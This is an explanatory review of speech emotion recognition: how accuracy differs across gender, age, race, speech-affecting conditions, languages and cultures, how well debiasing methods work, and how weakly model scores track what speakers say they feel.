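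Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found weaker effects of race. They fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D, then trained a second model to predict the size of the errors from each speaker's sex, race, ethnicity and age, along with 100 features of the speech. Race and ethnicity had little effect on the predicted errors, and age had a moderate one, mostly to the disadvantage of speakers aged 20 to 35. But the 100 features came from the emotion models and may carry information about race, which could have hidden some of its effect. The researchers also appear to have split the clips at random, so the training data probably included other clips of most of the test speakers.

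Ogunnubi and colleagues found that sex had the largest effect, and that its direction varied by emotion. Errors were larger for women on anger, disgust, neutral speech and sadness, and larger for men on fear and especially happiness. Lin, Wu and colleagues also found that models recognised happiness better in women in CREMA-D, by about 9 points of F1. But they found that models recognised sadness better in women too, by about 8 points, which contradicts Ogunnubi and colleagues' result. The two studies measured error and split the data differently, so it isn't clear which is closer to the truth.

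Qwen2-Audio's hit rates on CREMA-D differed by an average of 5.0 points between age groups and 6.5 points between ethnic groups, according to D'Asaro and colleagues. Both gaps are smaller than the gender gap. All three studies used recordings of actors speaking a few set sentences in English, so they provide little evidence about spontaneous speech and none about accents or dialects that the actors didn't use.

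### Differences between individuals

A model can be equally accurate on average for women and men but differ widely in accuracy between individual speakers. Wagner and colleagues calculated a separate CCC for each of the 19 podcast speakers with more than 200 test clips. Results were similar for most speakers, but all the models did badly on arousal and dominance for two of them. The best model also did badly on valence for one of those two. They conclude that such models are fair to gender groups but not to individual speakers.

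Some of this may come from the measure, since CCC tends to be low for anyone whose ratings hardly vary. But largely the same speakers were difficult for all the models. For arousal, the correlation between any two models' rankings of the speakers was between 0.73 and 0.96. Switching to a different model of the same type is therefore unlikely to help these people much. The rankings were less similar for valence, with correlations as low as 0.33, so the choice of product could matter more.

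*Only Subsets Matters*, an abstract published in February 2026, describes an attempt to correct both kinds of unfairness. The method first reduced bias related to the speaker's gender, then adjusted the outputs so that similar clips received similar treatment. Most clips benefited, but the ones that remained difficult came disproportionately from particular people. These clips also had extreme or unusual emotion ratings and very variable sound.

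*Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) recommends calculating performance for each speaker, rather than for each clip, and then comparing speakers. A supplier that did this could report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of speakers as well as the average. For an employee whom the software scores every day, that range is more informative than the gap in accuracy between women and men.

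### Autism, depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and deafness

Several conditions change the features of speech that models use to recognise emotion. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and flatter. Depression can make it slower and less varied in pitch. Some autistic people have unusually flat intonation, and others have unusually varied intonation. People who stutter may repeat, stretch or block on sounds. People who have been deaf since early childhood may have an unusual pitch or voice quality, because they can't fully monitor their speech by ear. A model that has learned to connect slow, quiet, even speech with sadness could label a contented person with Parkinson's disease as sad on every phone call.

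A sample of neutral speech would only partly solve this. It could correct for a voice that is always quiet. But if one person's pitch rises by one semitone in anger, while most people's rises by four, the model would still underestimate that person's anger. It would also need to account for how much their voice changes with emotion.

Problems can begin before the emotion model receives any sound. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* explains that speech systems assume how long pauses last, and may cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence. An emotion product that ends an utterance at a pause would score fragments, and a block in a stutterer's speech could fill much of a two-second segment. The survey also reports that voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter. Tsai and colleagues cite similar problems with dysarthria, a disorder in which poor muscle control makes speech unclear.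 A valence score that depends on recognising words is also likely to be less accurate for these speakers.

That evidence comes from speech recognition and turn-taking, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't show how large any error in emotion scores would be. None of the fairness studies described here gives results for any of these five conditions, and the two collections they use most don't record them. CREMA-D records gender, age, race and ethnicity, and MSP-Podcast provides only gender. The depression study mentioned earlier tested whether software could detect the illness in new speakers, not whether it could recognise emotion in people who have it.

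A proper test would also need different labels, preferably the speakers' own reports or ratings from people who know them well. Raters who have never met someone with Parkinson's disease may hear sadness in a flat voice, and a model that repeats their mistake would then appear accurate. Until a supplier has results from such a test, its average accuracy gives a buyer no basis for scoring people whose speech is affected in these ways.

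### Reducing a gap

The simplest remedy is to collect more speech from the group that the model works badly for. When that isn't possible, developers can change how much each clip counts in training. Reweighting multiplies the error on each clip by the total number of clips with that emotion, divided by the number of those clips that come from the speaker's group. In one of the unbalanced training sets made from CREMA-D, men spoke 240 of the angry clips and women spoke 12. Each man's clip gets a weight of 252 ÷ 240, or 1.05, and each woman's clip gets 252 ÷ 12, or 21. The two groups then have equal influence, but a model can easily learn details specific to the 12 clips from women.

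Reweighting requires the developer to know each speaker's group, so Lin, Chou and Lee tested two substitutes for this information. One used a separate model to infer gender from the voice, with 94 per cent accuracy. The other sorted the clips into 16 clusters of similar voices without naming any group.

Voice conversion changes the recordings themselves. Tsai and colleagues trained a model briefly and ranked the clips of each emotion by how confidently it recognised them. They assumed that the easy clips followed the dominant pattern in the data, such as anger in men's voices, and that the difficult ones were more likely to come from under-represented speakers. Software then changed the voice in each easy clip to match the speaker of a difficult one while trying to preserve the emotion. Adding the converted clips to the training data weakens the link between type of voice and emotion.

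Both teams used WavLM and the same artificially unbalanced version of CREMA-D, so their results are comparable. A smaller gap is better.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Gender gap in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.651 | 0.278 |
| Discarding clips until the groups are equal | 0.598 | 0.094 |
| Reweighting by recorded gender | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Reweighting by inferred gender | 0.647 | 0.197 |
| Reweighting by voice cluster | 0.642 | 0.237 |
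| Voice conversion | 0.653 | 0.233 |
| Random guessing | 0.360 | 0.060 |

Reweighting by recorded gender removed over a third of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, and inferred gender worked nearly as well. Discarding clips removed two-thirds of the gap but reduced accuracy more. Using voice clusters reduced the gender gap less, but it also reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.183 to 0.147 and between age groups from 0.153 to 0.140. Voice conversion left accuracy unchanged but barely reduced the gap for happiness, from 0.379 to 0.374. Pairing clips at random for conversion reduced the overall gap to 0.240, so most of the benefit came from the extra variety of voices.

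These fixes address an imbalance that the researchers created themselves. They may do less to reduce a gap caused by compression, biased labels or speech unlike anything in the training data.

Adversarial training is meant to stop a model from using group differences at all. Gorrostieta and colleagues trained a second model, the adversary, to predict the speaker's gender from the main model's arousal score and from whether raters had called the clip high or low in arousal. They penalised the main model when the adversary predicted correctly, and compared this method with a simpler penalty for unequal hit rates.

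| Arousal, MSP-Podcast | Overall CCC | Women's CCC minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.684 | −0.234 |
| Adversarial training | 0.518 | 0.072 |
| Penalty for unequal hit rates | 0.661 | −0.171 |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and its results varied widely from one training run to the next. The researchers preferred the simple penalty, but neither method clearly helped women. Women spoke 67 per cent of the test clips, so if the overall CCC is roughly an average weighted by clips, the women's CCC was about 0.61 without a remedy, 0.54 after adversarial training and 0.60 with the penalty. The men's figures were about 0.84, 0.47 and 0.78. These estimates are approximate because CCCs don't combine exactly in this way, but they suggest that the gap narrowed mainly because scores for men got worse. A buyer should ask for each group's accuracy before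 and after a correction, not just the change in the gap.

Pang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a speech language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio with a penalty on the largest gender gap among three languages. A strong fixed penalty halved the average gap, from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but lowered F1 from 47.5 to 29.7. When they let the penalty grow only while the gap on development clips was too large, F1 rose to 51.4 and the average gap was 4.3 points. They report only one training run for each setting, so the smaller reduction in the gap may be due to chance, but the drop in F1 under the strong penalty is too large to dismiss as chance.

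### Whether some disparity is unavoidable

In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi argued that a model must treat groups differently to some extent if it represents their voices and their words in overlapping ways. A speech network represents a recording as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Some directions in that space correspond to what the person said, and others to the voice, including its apparent gender, age and accent. A change of voice doesn't affect a score based on the words if the two kinds of direction are at right angles. But if a word direction and a voice direction meet at 60 degrees, half the distance between two groups' voices carries over into the score, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

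Shamsaie and Modarressi compare eight directions of each kind and define leakage as the average squared cosine between them. For scores that are weighted sums of the network's numbers, they prove that:

average squared difference between groups ≥ ρ² × δ² × leakage ÷ 8

Here δ is the distance between the two groups' voices, and ρ² is the share of the score that depends on the word directions. Among ten existing networks, WavLM had the lowest leakage, at 0.29. At that level, a score that depends entirely on the word directions typically differs between groups by about 0.19 times δ. Across the ten networks, the correlation between leakage and the measured differences was 0.93.

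This result averages over many possible scores, so a developer might still find one with a smaller difference. A companion result sets a minimum for every sufficiently accurate score, but only when the groups differ exactly along the direction where leakage is greatest. In WavLM, where the largest cosine is 0.62, this minimum is about 0.22 times δ when ρ is 0.9.

The minimum applies only while the network is unchanged. Shamsaie and Modarressi added a small network to WavLM and trained it to keep the directions apart, using equal numbers of clips from each type of voice. Leakage fell to 0.08 and the largest cosine to 0.31, and at those values the minimum in the companion result is zero. On real speech, the gender gap in average hit rate on CREMA-D fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and the gap in valence CCC on MSP-Podcast from 0.07 to 0.03. A supplier therefore can't cite this theorem as proof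 that a gap in its product can't be reduced.

The theorem is also less relevant to emotion than it may seem, because it concerns the overlap between voice and words rather than between voice and emotion. It limits differences in average scores but doesn't limit differences in accuracy. Most of the measurements come from 28,800 clips that one synthesiser produced in 24 voices.

The pitch example gives a simpler reason to expect some errors to persist. If two people sound the same in a short recording, but one is annoyed and the other is speaking normally, the software can't distinguish them, however the model's numbers are adjusted. It would need more speech from each person, or information from outside the recording.

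## Checking whether a model works across languages and cultures

The largest collections of labelled emotional speech are in English, so many models learn mainly from English speakers and English-speaking raters. A company that uses such a model in Seoul, or on a Korean applicant in London, assumes that emotions sound much the same in every language and culture. Experiments on listeners and on software suggest that this is partly true, more so for arousal than for valence.

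### How well people recognise emotion in foreign voices

In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures* (2001), Scherer, Banse and Wallbott played 30 recordings by four German radio actors to 428 students in nine countries. The actors spoke nonsense sentences, such as "Hat sundig pron you venzy", built from syllables of six European languages, so the words did not reveal the emotion. The students chose from four emotions and neutral.

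| % correct | Neutral | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German listeners | 88 | 79 | 74 | 48 | 80 | 74 |
| Seven other Western countries | 72 | 77 | 70 | 44 | 72 | 67 |
| Indonesian listeners | 70 | 64 | 38 | 28 | 58 | 52 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every group did far better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 66 per cent across the nine countries. The groups made similar mistakes, and the average correlation between two countries' error patterns was 0.85. But the Indonesians did clearly worse than the Germans, especially on fear, which they heard as sadness a third of the time. Accuracy mostly fell as the listeners' language became less like German. Dutch and English speakers did slightly better than Italian, French and Spanish speakers, although the French-speaking Swiss came second overall. The differences between Western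 countries were not statistically significant.

The researchers' choice of clips probably favoured the Germans. They started with 88 recordings and kept ones whose emotion a group of German students had heard clearly, so a clip that made more sense to Indonesians than to Germans had little chance of being chosen. Because all the actors were German, the study also can't show whether the Indonesians would have done better with Indonesian voices or simply found the task strange.

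In *When speech becomes emotional*, Liang (2025) dealt with the second problem by using speakers and listeners from two cultures. Eight Dutch and eight Korean actors said the same nonsense sentence, which fits the sound patterns of both languages, in eight emotions. The listeners were 31 Dutch and 24 Korean students, and neither group knew the other's language. They chose from nine options, including neutral, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

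| % correct | Dutch voices | Korean voices |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch listeners | 47 | 38 |
| Korean listeners | 36 | 43 |

The in-group advantage is the tendency to recognise emotion better in voices from one's own culture. Here it is the average for own-language voices minus the average for foreign ones, (47 + 43) ÷ 2 − (38 + 36) ÷ 2, or 8 percentage points. Differences in the listeners' general skill and in how clearly the two groups of actors performed cancel out. Everyone heard the Korean voices first, but any benefit from practice cancels out too. The true advantage may still be somewhat smaller, because the researchers had kept the clips that listeners from the actor's own country recognised best.

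*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in foreign voices at rates above chance, but did better with voices from their own culture. This advantage was larger when the speaker's and listener's cultures differed more on Hofstede's dimensions, which score countries on values such as individualism.

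An in-group advantage can also appear within one country. *Cultural in-group advantage* studied African American and European American students, and international students from Africa and Europe, and found an advantage sometimes by culture and less often by race. An earlier meta-analysis of both faces and voices, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), found that members of a majority were worse at judging the emotions of members of a minority than the reverse. If that holds for voices, raters drawn from the majority will tend to mislabel the emotions of minority speakers.

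### Emotional dialects and other explanations

The psychologists Elfenbein and Ambady explain the in-group advantage by comparing cultures to dialects. In their theory, people everywhere express emotion in mostly the same ways, but each culture adds variations that outsiders may miss. Laukka and colleagues tested this in 2016 with native English speakers from the United States, Australia, India, Kenya and Singapore, so nobody was listening to a foreign language. According to In-Mind's *How the voice gives away what you are feeling*, people in different countries used slightly different vocal cues to express and recognise emotion. The cues matched better when speaker and listener came from the same country.

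*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* sets out another possible explanation, that listeners try harder with their own group. A 2014 experiment by Laukka, Neiberg and Elfenbein makes it unlikely that effort explains the whole advantage. They trained each program on recordings from one of the same five countries. In-Mind reports that the programs also recognised emotions from the other countries, but were more accurate on the country they had learned from. Programs don't try harder for one group, so the difference must have come from the recordings. Some of it could still have come from equipment or acting styles common to one country's recordings.

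Critics of these studies also object to the short list of answers. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* notes that a fixed list may inflate recognition rates because listeners can make informed guesses. Scherer and colleagues reply that joy, as the only positive option, should then have been the easiest to identify, yet it was the hardest. That is a good reply to the objection for one guessing strategy, but listeners may use others. A short list probably inflates results for both familiar and foreign voices, so it casts more doubt on the 66 per cent than on the gap between groups.

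Stereotyped acting could bias the results in either direction. If actors everywhere have picked up the same stereotypes from films, studies of acted speech will overstate how well people recognise emotion in ordinary foreign voices. Scherer and colleagues doubt that Hollywood had much influence on their German actors, because German cinemas nearly always show foreign films dubbed. But if each country has its own stage conventions, acted speech will exaggerate the in-group advantage. In either case, recognition rates from acted speech can't safely be applied to customers on the telephone.

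Language differences can't fully explain the advantage, because it also appears in sounds without words. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners in Poland and the United Kingdom recognised emotions in German laughter about 6 per cent more accurately than listeners in India and Hong Kong.

### How much varies by culture and how much by person

A culture's average may still be a poor guide to an individual. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, analysed 3,252 minutes of speech by 432 people, most of it probably acted, in which the intended emotion was known. They reduced the acoustic measurements to seven factors, such as loudness and voice quality, and fitted a model that scores each emotion as a weighted sum of the factors. Each weight has several parts:

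weight = shared part + adjustment for culture + adjustment for sex + adjustment for speaker

One model adjusted for both culture and individual speaker, so loudness, for example, might count towards anger in everyone, a little more in Kenyan speakers, and less in one particular Kenyan man. The part shared by all speakers contributed only 20 to 25 per cent of the model's predictions. The adjustment for the individual speaker contributed most for every emotion except surprise, and the adjustment for culture came second for most emotions.

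With the shared part alone, the model identified 41 per cent of emotions on average. Adding culture raised this to 49 per cent, and adding sex and speaker raised it to 70 per cent. The researchers calculated these figures on the same recordings they used to fit the model, which favours the more complex versions, but the full version also did best in a comparison that penalises complexity. A model of this type identified only 23 per cent of emotions in people whose recordings were not used to fit it, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Larger networks do better on new speakers, partly because seven factors leave out much of the sound.

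The share due to culture is uncertain. "Culture" here means a combination of country and language, and each collection of recordings usually covers only one combination, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from how each team recorded and directed its speakers. The finding about individuals has a clearer practical consequence, since a supplier that adjusts its model for each country will still miss much of the variation between people in that country.

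### How languages use the same features

Languages also use pitch, loudness and timing for purposes unrelated to emotion. In Mandarin, a tone language, the syllable "ma" means "mother" when the pitch is high and level and "horse" when it dips and rises. Training on English does not require a model to separate pitch that identifies a word from pitch that expresses a feeling.

Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured the pitch of emotional speech in Mandarin, German and English. With the three languages combined, mean pitch was 4.8 semitones higher in angry speech than in neutral speech, and about 4.6 higher in happy speech. This is some evidence of a common pattern, but the two increases are so similar that they give little help in telling anger from happiness. Emotion accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in mean pitch, while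 the speaker's gender accounted for far more.

Mean pitch was highest for happiness in Mandarin but for anger in German and English, though in English the effect of emotion on mean pitch was not statistically significant. Geng and colleagues suggest that Mandarin speakers may need extra effort to express emotion while preserving the tones. The collections also differ in ways other than language. All the German recordings come from one male actor, so the German pattern may be specific to him.

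Word stress causes similar difficulties. In Liang's Dutch example, "KAnon" (a list of saints) and "kaNON" (a large gun) differ only in which syllable is stressed. Korean has no word stress, but a pitch movement marks off each short phrase. Software trained on Dutch might treat these regular movements as signs of liveliness. Linguists also usually describe Dutch rhythm as based on stressed syllables and Korean rhythm as based on all syllables, so the software can't interpret timing the same way in both languages.

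In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?*, Wei, Aneja and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 expressive recordings in seven languages to test models that detect which words a speaker emphasises. Models trained on one language did worse on others, particularly on unrelated types of language, but training on several languages helped substantially. An emotion model could similarly mistake a language's ordinary emphasis for unusual emphasis, or the reverse.

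Politeness can change the voice as well. Where people show respect by speaking quietly and evenly to a superior, an interviewee who is pleased to be there could get a low arousal score.

### Training in one language and testing in another

The closest comparison of two languages uses MSP-Podcast, the English podcast collection, and BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin collection labelled under the same scheme. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* describes two versions of the WavLM network, one trained on 104 hours of English and the other on 102 hours of Mandarin, and tests both on Mandarin clips. On the development set, the English version's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was roughly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin version's for arousal and valence, but only 0.014 lower for dominance.

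The researchers also adapted the English version by training it further on small amounts of Mandarin. The table shows results on the test set.

| CCC on Mandarin speech | Trained on 102 hours of Mandarin | English version, adapted | Mandarin used to adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 hours |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 hours |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 hours |

Adaptation greatly reduced the labelling needed. Two hours of labelled Mandarin were enough to match, on arousal, the model trained on 102 hours, while valence needed 20 hours. But valence scores were poor even with all 102 hours. By comparison, a WavLM baseline in the 2025 challenge reached 0.639 on English podcasts. A supplier could truthfully say that its valence model loses almost no performance when moved to Mandarin, even though it hardly works in Mandarin. Buyers should ask for the score in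 the new language as well as the size of the drop.

The researchers suspect that WavLM does badly on Mandarin valence because its pre-training data was mostly English. This would fit the evidence that networks judge valence partly by recognising words. Faulty labels are another possible cause of the poor Mandarin results, particularly for dominance, where the Mandarin version's CCC fell from 0.307 on the development set to 0.087 on the test set.

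Results for emotion categories are also mixed. *A Layer-Anchoring Strategy for Enhancing Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024) uses the same two collections with four emotions, and matches similar layers of the network across the two languages. In Mandarin, its best model correctly identified 60 per cent of each emotion on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

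Geng and colleagues compared neural networks with six Mandarin speakers and six German speakers, none of whom knew the other group's language. The listeners were generally better than the networks at recognising emotion across languages. After the researchers fine-tuned small added parts of the networks on the new language, the networks came close to native listeners. With 12 listeners, this is only a rough comparison. The German recordings also came from a single actor, so the networks fine-tuned on German were tested on the same voice.

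Audio language models can handle many languages without separate training, but they don't necessarily handle them well. *VoxEmo*, the benchmark of 35 collections, spans 15 languages. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 did worse than conventional trained models on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible, even with the best of five sets of instructions. On eight collections, both had a macro-F1 below 0.20.

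*VoxEmo* also hints that the best instructions for these models depend on the language. Telling Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the speech first improved its results on six of the seven natural collections, all six in English or Mandarin. The exception was in Urdu, which such models have probably learned less about, although that collection has only 400 clips. Among acted collections, asking for a description of the voice gave the best result on 13 of the 18 that were not in English, but on only three of the ten in English. Instructions that a supplier tuned on English calls may therefore be unsuitable for other languages.

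### Separating language from recordings and labels

A new language usually comes with new microphones, a new style of speech and new raters, any of which can lower a score. Vlasenko and colleagues tried an English-trained model on a German talk show, and it failed completely on valence. German is much closer to English than Mandarin is, so linguistic distance can't explain that failure. The two podcast collections are better matched, which probably helped the English model in the Mandarin test.

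Even BIIC-Podcast and MSP-Podcast differ. BIIC-Podcast includes monologues and other audio besides podcasts. *EMO-SUPERB* reports that college students labelled it, whereas online workers labelled much of MSP-Podcast. *EMO-SUPERB* also gives at least five raters for each Mandarin clip in BIIC-Podcast, but *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* gives three to five. Fewer raters would lower the highest score any model could reach.

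A buyer can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model trained on English podcasts has a CCC of 0.60 on new English podcasts, 0.45 on English telephone calls and 0.35 on Mandarin telephone calls. Switching from podcasts to calls lowers the CCC by 0.15. The further drop of 0.10 could come from the language, the culture or the labels. If a model trained on plenty of Mandarin calls also scores 0.35 on the Mandarin calls, training on English doesn't explain the further drop, and those calls may be harder to score or have noisier labels.

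A stricter test would use recordings of bilingual people speaking both languages on the same equipment, with raters from both cultures labelling every clip. This would keep the voices and microphones constant. It would also show when the two groups of raters hear different emotions in the same clip, in which case no single score could match both groups' labels.

Translation is also a problem when the labels are words. The Korean option for "joy" in Liang's study was "haengbok", the ordinary word for happiness, which can be much calmer than joy. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri cite research showing that emotion words vary more in meaning between languages than words for objects, such as "mountain". Rating emotion on scales such as valence avoids some of this variation, but raters in different cultures may still use the ends of a scale differently.

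### What carries over

There is a good case that part of vocal emotion is universal. Listeners in very different countries make similar mistakes about the same voices, which would be unlikely if each culture had invented its own system. Scherer and colleagues add that many mammals share some of the acoustic features of emotional signals. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, who stress variation, still found that an emotion's acoustic pattern in one culture was more like the pattern for the same emotion elsewhere than the pattern for a different emotion.

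The software results are similar for arousal, which an English model predicted reasonably well in Mandarin with no Mandarin training. It therefore makes sense to start from an existing model when building one for a new language. But even strong emotion is expressed somewhat differently across languages and cultures. In Liang's study, Korean listeners recognised high-arousal emotions about equally well in both languages, while Dutch listeners were 12 points better with Dutch voices.

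### A second-language speaker interviewed in English

Suppose a Korean nurse applies for a job in Manchester, and software scores her interview for positivity and energy. She speaks good English, but pauses to find words and carries over some phrasing from Korean. The software might treat the pauses as low energy and wrongly transcribe some of the words it uses to score positivity. English raters could make similar mistakes, so agreement with their labels would not show that the software's scores were accurate.

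None of the tests above covers her situation. The Mandarin podcasts show how a model handles Mandarin speakers speaking Mandarin, and her English differs from both Korean and the English of someone born in Manchester. *EM2LDL* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer, with spontaneous speech by people who switch between English, Mandarin and Cantonese within an utterance, as many do in Hong Kong and Macao. But being interviewed in a weaker language is different from mixing everyday languages with friends.

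Before an employer could use a Korean speaker's score from an interview in English, the supplier would need to test the model's accuracy on other Korean speakers interviewed in English, none of whom were in the model's training data. Two panels should label the recordings, one of native English speakers and one of Koreans fluent in English. The supplier should report the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) and the average signed error for these speakers and for native English speakers in the same kind of interview. Results for Spanish speakers could not replace this test, because Spanish affects a person's English differently than Korean does.

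The supplier should also record each person answering similar neutral questions in both languages. If the model scores the English answers half a point lower on valence, but bilingual raters hear no difference, the model is giving people lower scores for speaking English as a second language. The raters are necessary because some people do sound more tense in a language they find difficult.

A last test would compare speakers with different levels of English. Among recordings that raters judged equally positive and energetic, the scores should not rise with the speakers' marks in an English examination or fall with the number of pauses. If they do, the scores partly measure the nurse's English, which the employer could test openly and more accurately.

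## Checking the score against what speakers feel

The accuracy tests described so far compare a model's output with labels from raters, or with the emotion that a researcher asked an actor to perform. Neither kind of label records what the speaker felt. The main scientific objection to voice emotion systems rests on this gap:

1. A model predicts how a voice sounds to raters.
2. How a voice sounds to raters is an uncertain guide to what the speaker feels.
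3. So a good score against raters does not show that the model detects feelings.

The first premise holds for most models trained on natural speech, but some trained on acted speech learn to predict the emotion the actor was told to perform. Giordano and colleagues treat the choice between listeners' labels and actors' instructions as separate from the question of reliability. Even raters who agreed perfectly would only be describing how a clip sounds. In Giordano and colleagues' Italian collection, the label listeners chose most often matched the performed emotion for 92 per cent of neutral clips but only 67 per cent of fearful ones.

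A model's agreement with raters does not establish how well its scores match speakers' feelings, which is a narrower conclusion than critics sometimes draw. Suppose the model's scores correlate with the raters' labels at 0.8, and the labels correlate with the speakers' feelings at 0.4. If the model has no information about the feelings beyond what the raters heard, its scores should correlate with the feelings at about 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. In principle, the correlation could be anywhere between −0.23 and 0.87, because the model might detect cues that the raters missed, or miss the cues that made the raters right. To measure it, researchers have to ask the speakers what they felt.

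### Raters, models and speakers compared

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) made this comparison with two English collections. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes at a time and then rated their own valence and arousal. In IEMOCAP, actors rated short segments of their own dialogues after watching the recordings. The researchers fine-tuned WavLM on raters' labels from MSP-Podcast, then compared its scores on both collections with raters' labels and the speakers' own ratings.

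| Agreement (CCC) | MuSE, arousal | MuSE, valence | IEMOCAP, arousal | IEMOCAP, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Model and raters | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The MuSE results support the second premise, most clearly for arousal. The model agreed fairly well with raters about how energised people sounded, but its scores were useless as a guide to how energised they felt. Valence did better, at 0.26 when the model received whole monologues and 0.11 when it scored them segment by segment. The lower figure is close to 0.42 × 0.30, or 0.13, as one would expect from a model that knows only what raters hear. (CCCs don't multiply exactly as correlations do, so this is a rough check.)

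Part of the disagreement could arise because each speaker gave one rating for two minutes of talk while raters judged segments of about 12 seconds. But averaging the raters' scores over each monologue raised their agreement with speakers on valence only to 0.35, and agreement on arousal fell to −0.18.

The IEMOCAP figures are much better, but they are weaker evidence about feelings. The actors rated themselves afterwards, while watching their own performances, so they were judging much as the raters did. El-Tawil and colleagues also think this delay probably explains the closer agreement. A supplier could get similarly good figures by asking employees to rate recordings of themselves, but would mainly learn whether employees hear their own voices as others do.

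El-Tawil and colleagues also tested whether outsiders judge a speaker's feelings better when the topic matters to the speaker. They had the language model gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5 and then estimate the speaker's valence. On MuSE, the model's agreement with the speakers on valence was 0.8 for the most significant samples and close to zero for the least significant.

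This result is promising for systems that use words, but it offers little support for those that claim to read tone, because gpt-oss-20B worked from text and the text models consistently did better than WavLM in this comparison. The effect of significance may also be partly statistical. If people describe important events in more extreme terms, both good and bad, their valence ratings will be more spread out, which tends to raise the CCC. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this could be because very positive and very negative samples cancel out. In any case, an agent explaining a refund policy is usually talking about something of little personal significance.

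### Models trained on speakers' own reports

These models may have failed because they learned from the wrong labels, so several teams have trained models directly on what speakers said they felt.

In *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026) controlled the words by having 560 German adults read fixed sentences into their phones in the evening. Some sentences were positive, some negative and some neutral, such as "The plate is on the round table." The participants also rated how pleasant and how activated they felt on six-point scales. The phone extracted two sets of acoustic features from the recordings, the 88 in eGeMAPS and a larger set of 6,373, and then deleted the audio.

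Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, let 934 students in the United States choose their own words. The students recorded short descriptions of their situation, thoughts and feelings, and rated their contentment, sadness and energy on four- or five-point scales. Both studies tested the models on people whose recordings were not in the training data. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and reported feelings, where 0 means no relation.

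| Study and feeling reported | Sound measurements | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences (9,877 recordings): pleasantness | 0.02 to 0.03 | Words controlled |
| Fixed sentences: activation | 0.12 to 0.13 | Words controlled |
| Spoken diary (12,285 recordings): contentment | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Spoken diary: energy | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Spoken diary: sadness | No usable prediction | 0.23 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. In the diary study, the sound measurements accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in contentment, and the transcripts for about 13 per cent. By comparison, tone alone predicts raters' valence labels on podcasts with a CCC of about 0.4. The difference in statistics probably doesn't explain the gap, because a CCC is never higher than the ordinary correlation for the same scores.

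The fixed-sentence recordings did contain usable information about the speakers, since a model could identify a speaker's sex from the same measurements about 92 per cent of the time. But reading set sentences aloud may suppress emotion, and phones and rooms vary, so there is reason to expect somewhat better results from spontaneous speech on good equipment.

Older sound measurements are another possible weakness, but the diary study also used a wav2vec 2.0 network that Wagner and colleagues had fine-tuned on podcasts, with a new output model trained on the students' reports. It reached 0.32 for both contentment and energy, at best about half of what the same type of network had scored against podcast raters' judgements. It did no better than the transcripts in the diary study, and Koch and colleagues think it was probably picking up some of the words. Errors tended to fall as the amount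 of speech rose to about 30 seconds, so products that score two-second segments may be less accurate.

An earlier preprint, *Semantic content outperforms speech prosody in predicting affective experience in naturalistic settings*, reports similar results from two field studies of 409 and 687 people. The typical correlation was 0.17 for prosody and 0.33 for the content of speech. The preprint appears to come from the same research group and may share participants with the studies above, so it is not clearly independent confirmation.

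In independent work, Weidman, Sun and colleagues (2020, *(Not) Hearing Happiness*) tested whether software could track changes in one person's happiness. These changes matter more to a manager who monitors the same agents every day than differences between strangers do. Across three studies with a combined N of 20,197, participants repeatedly reported how happy they felt and supplied recordings of speech and background sound. Three kinds of machine learning and two sets of acoustic features gave "minimal predictive insight" above chance. Human coders did no better, which suggests that everyday recordings may contain little information about happiness that either people or software could detect.

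The most encouraging result comes from *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, a longitudinal study that used a mobile app. It reports that students' voices changed with their own daily mood, and that most of the difference between positive and negative days was in acoustic features. Students also spoke in fewer utterances on positive days. The link between voice and mood conflicts with Weidman and colleagues' findings, so the question is still open. But finding an association across many days is much easier than reading someone's mood correctly on one day. The study also found no reliable link between voice and arousal, the dimension that should be easiest for software to detect.

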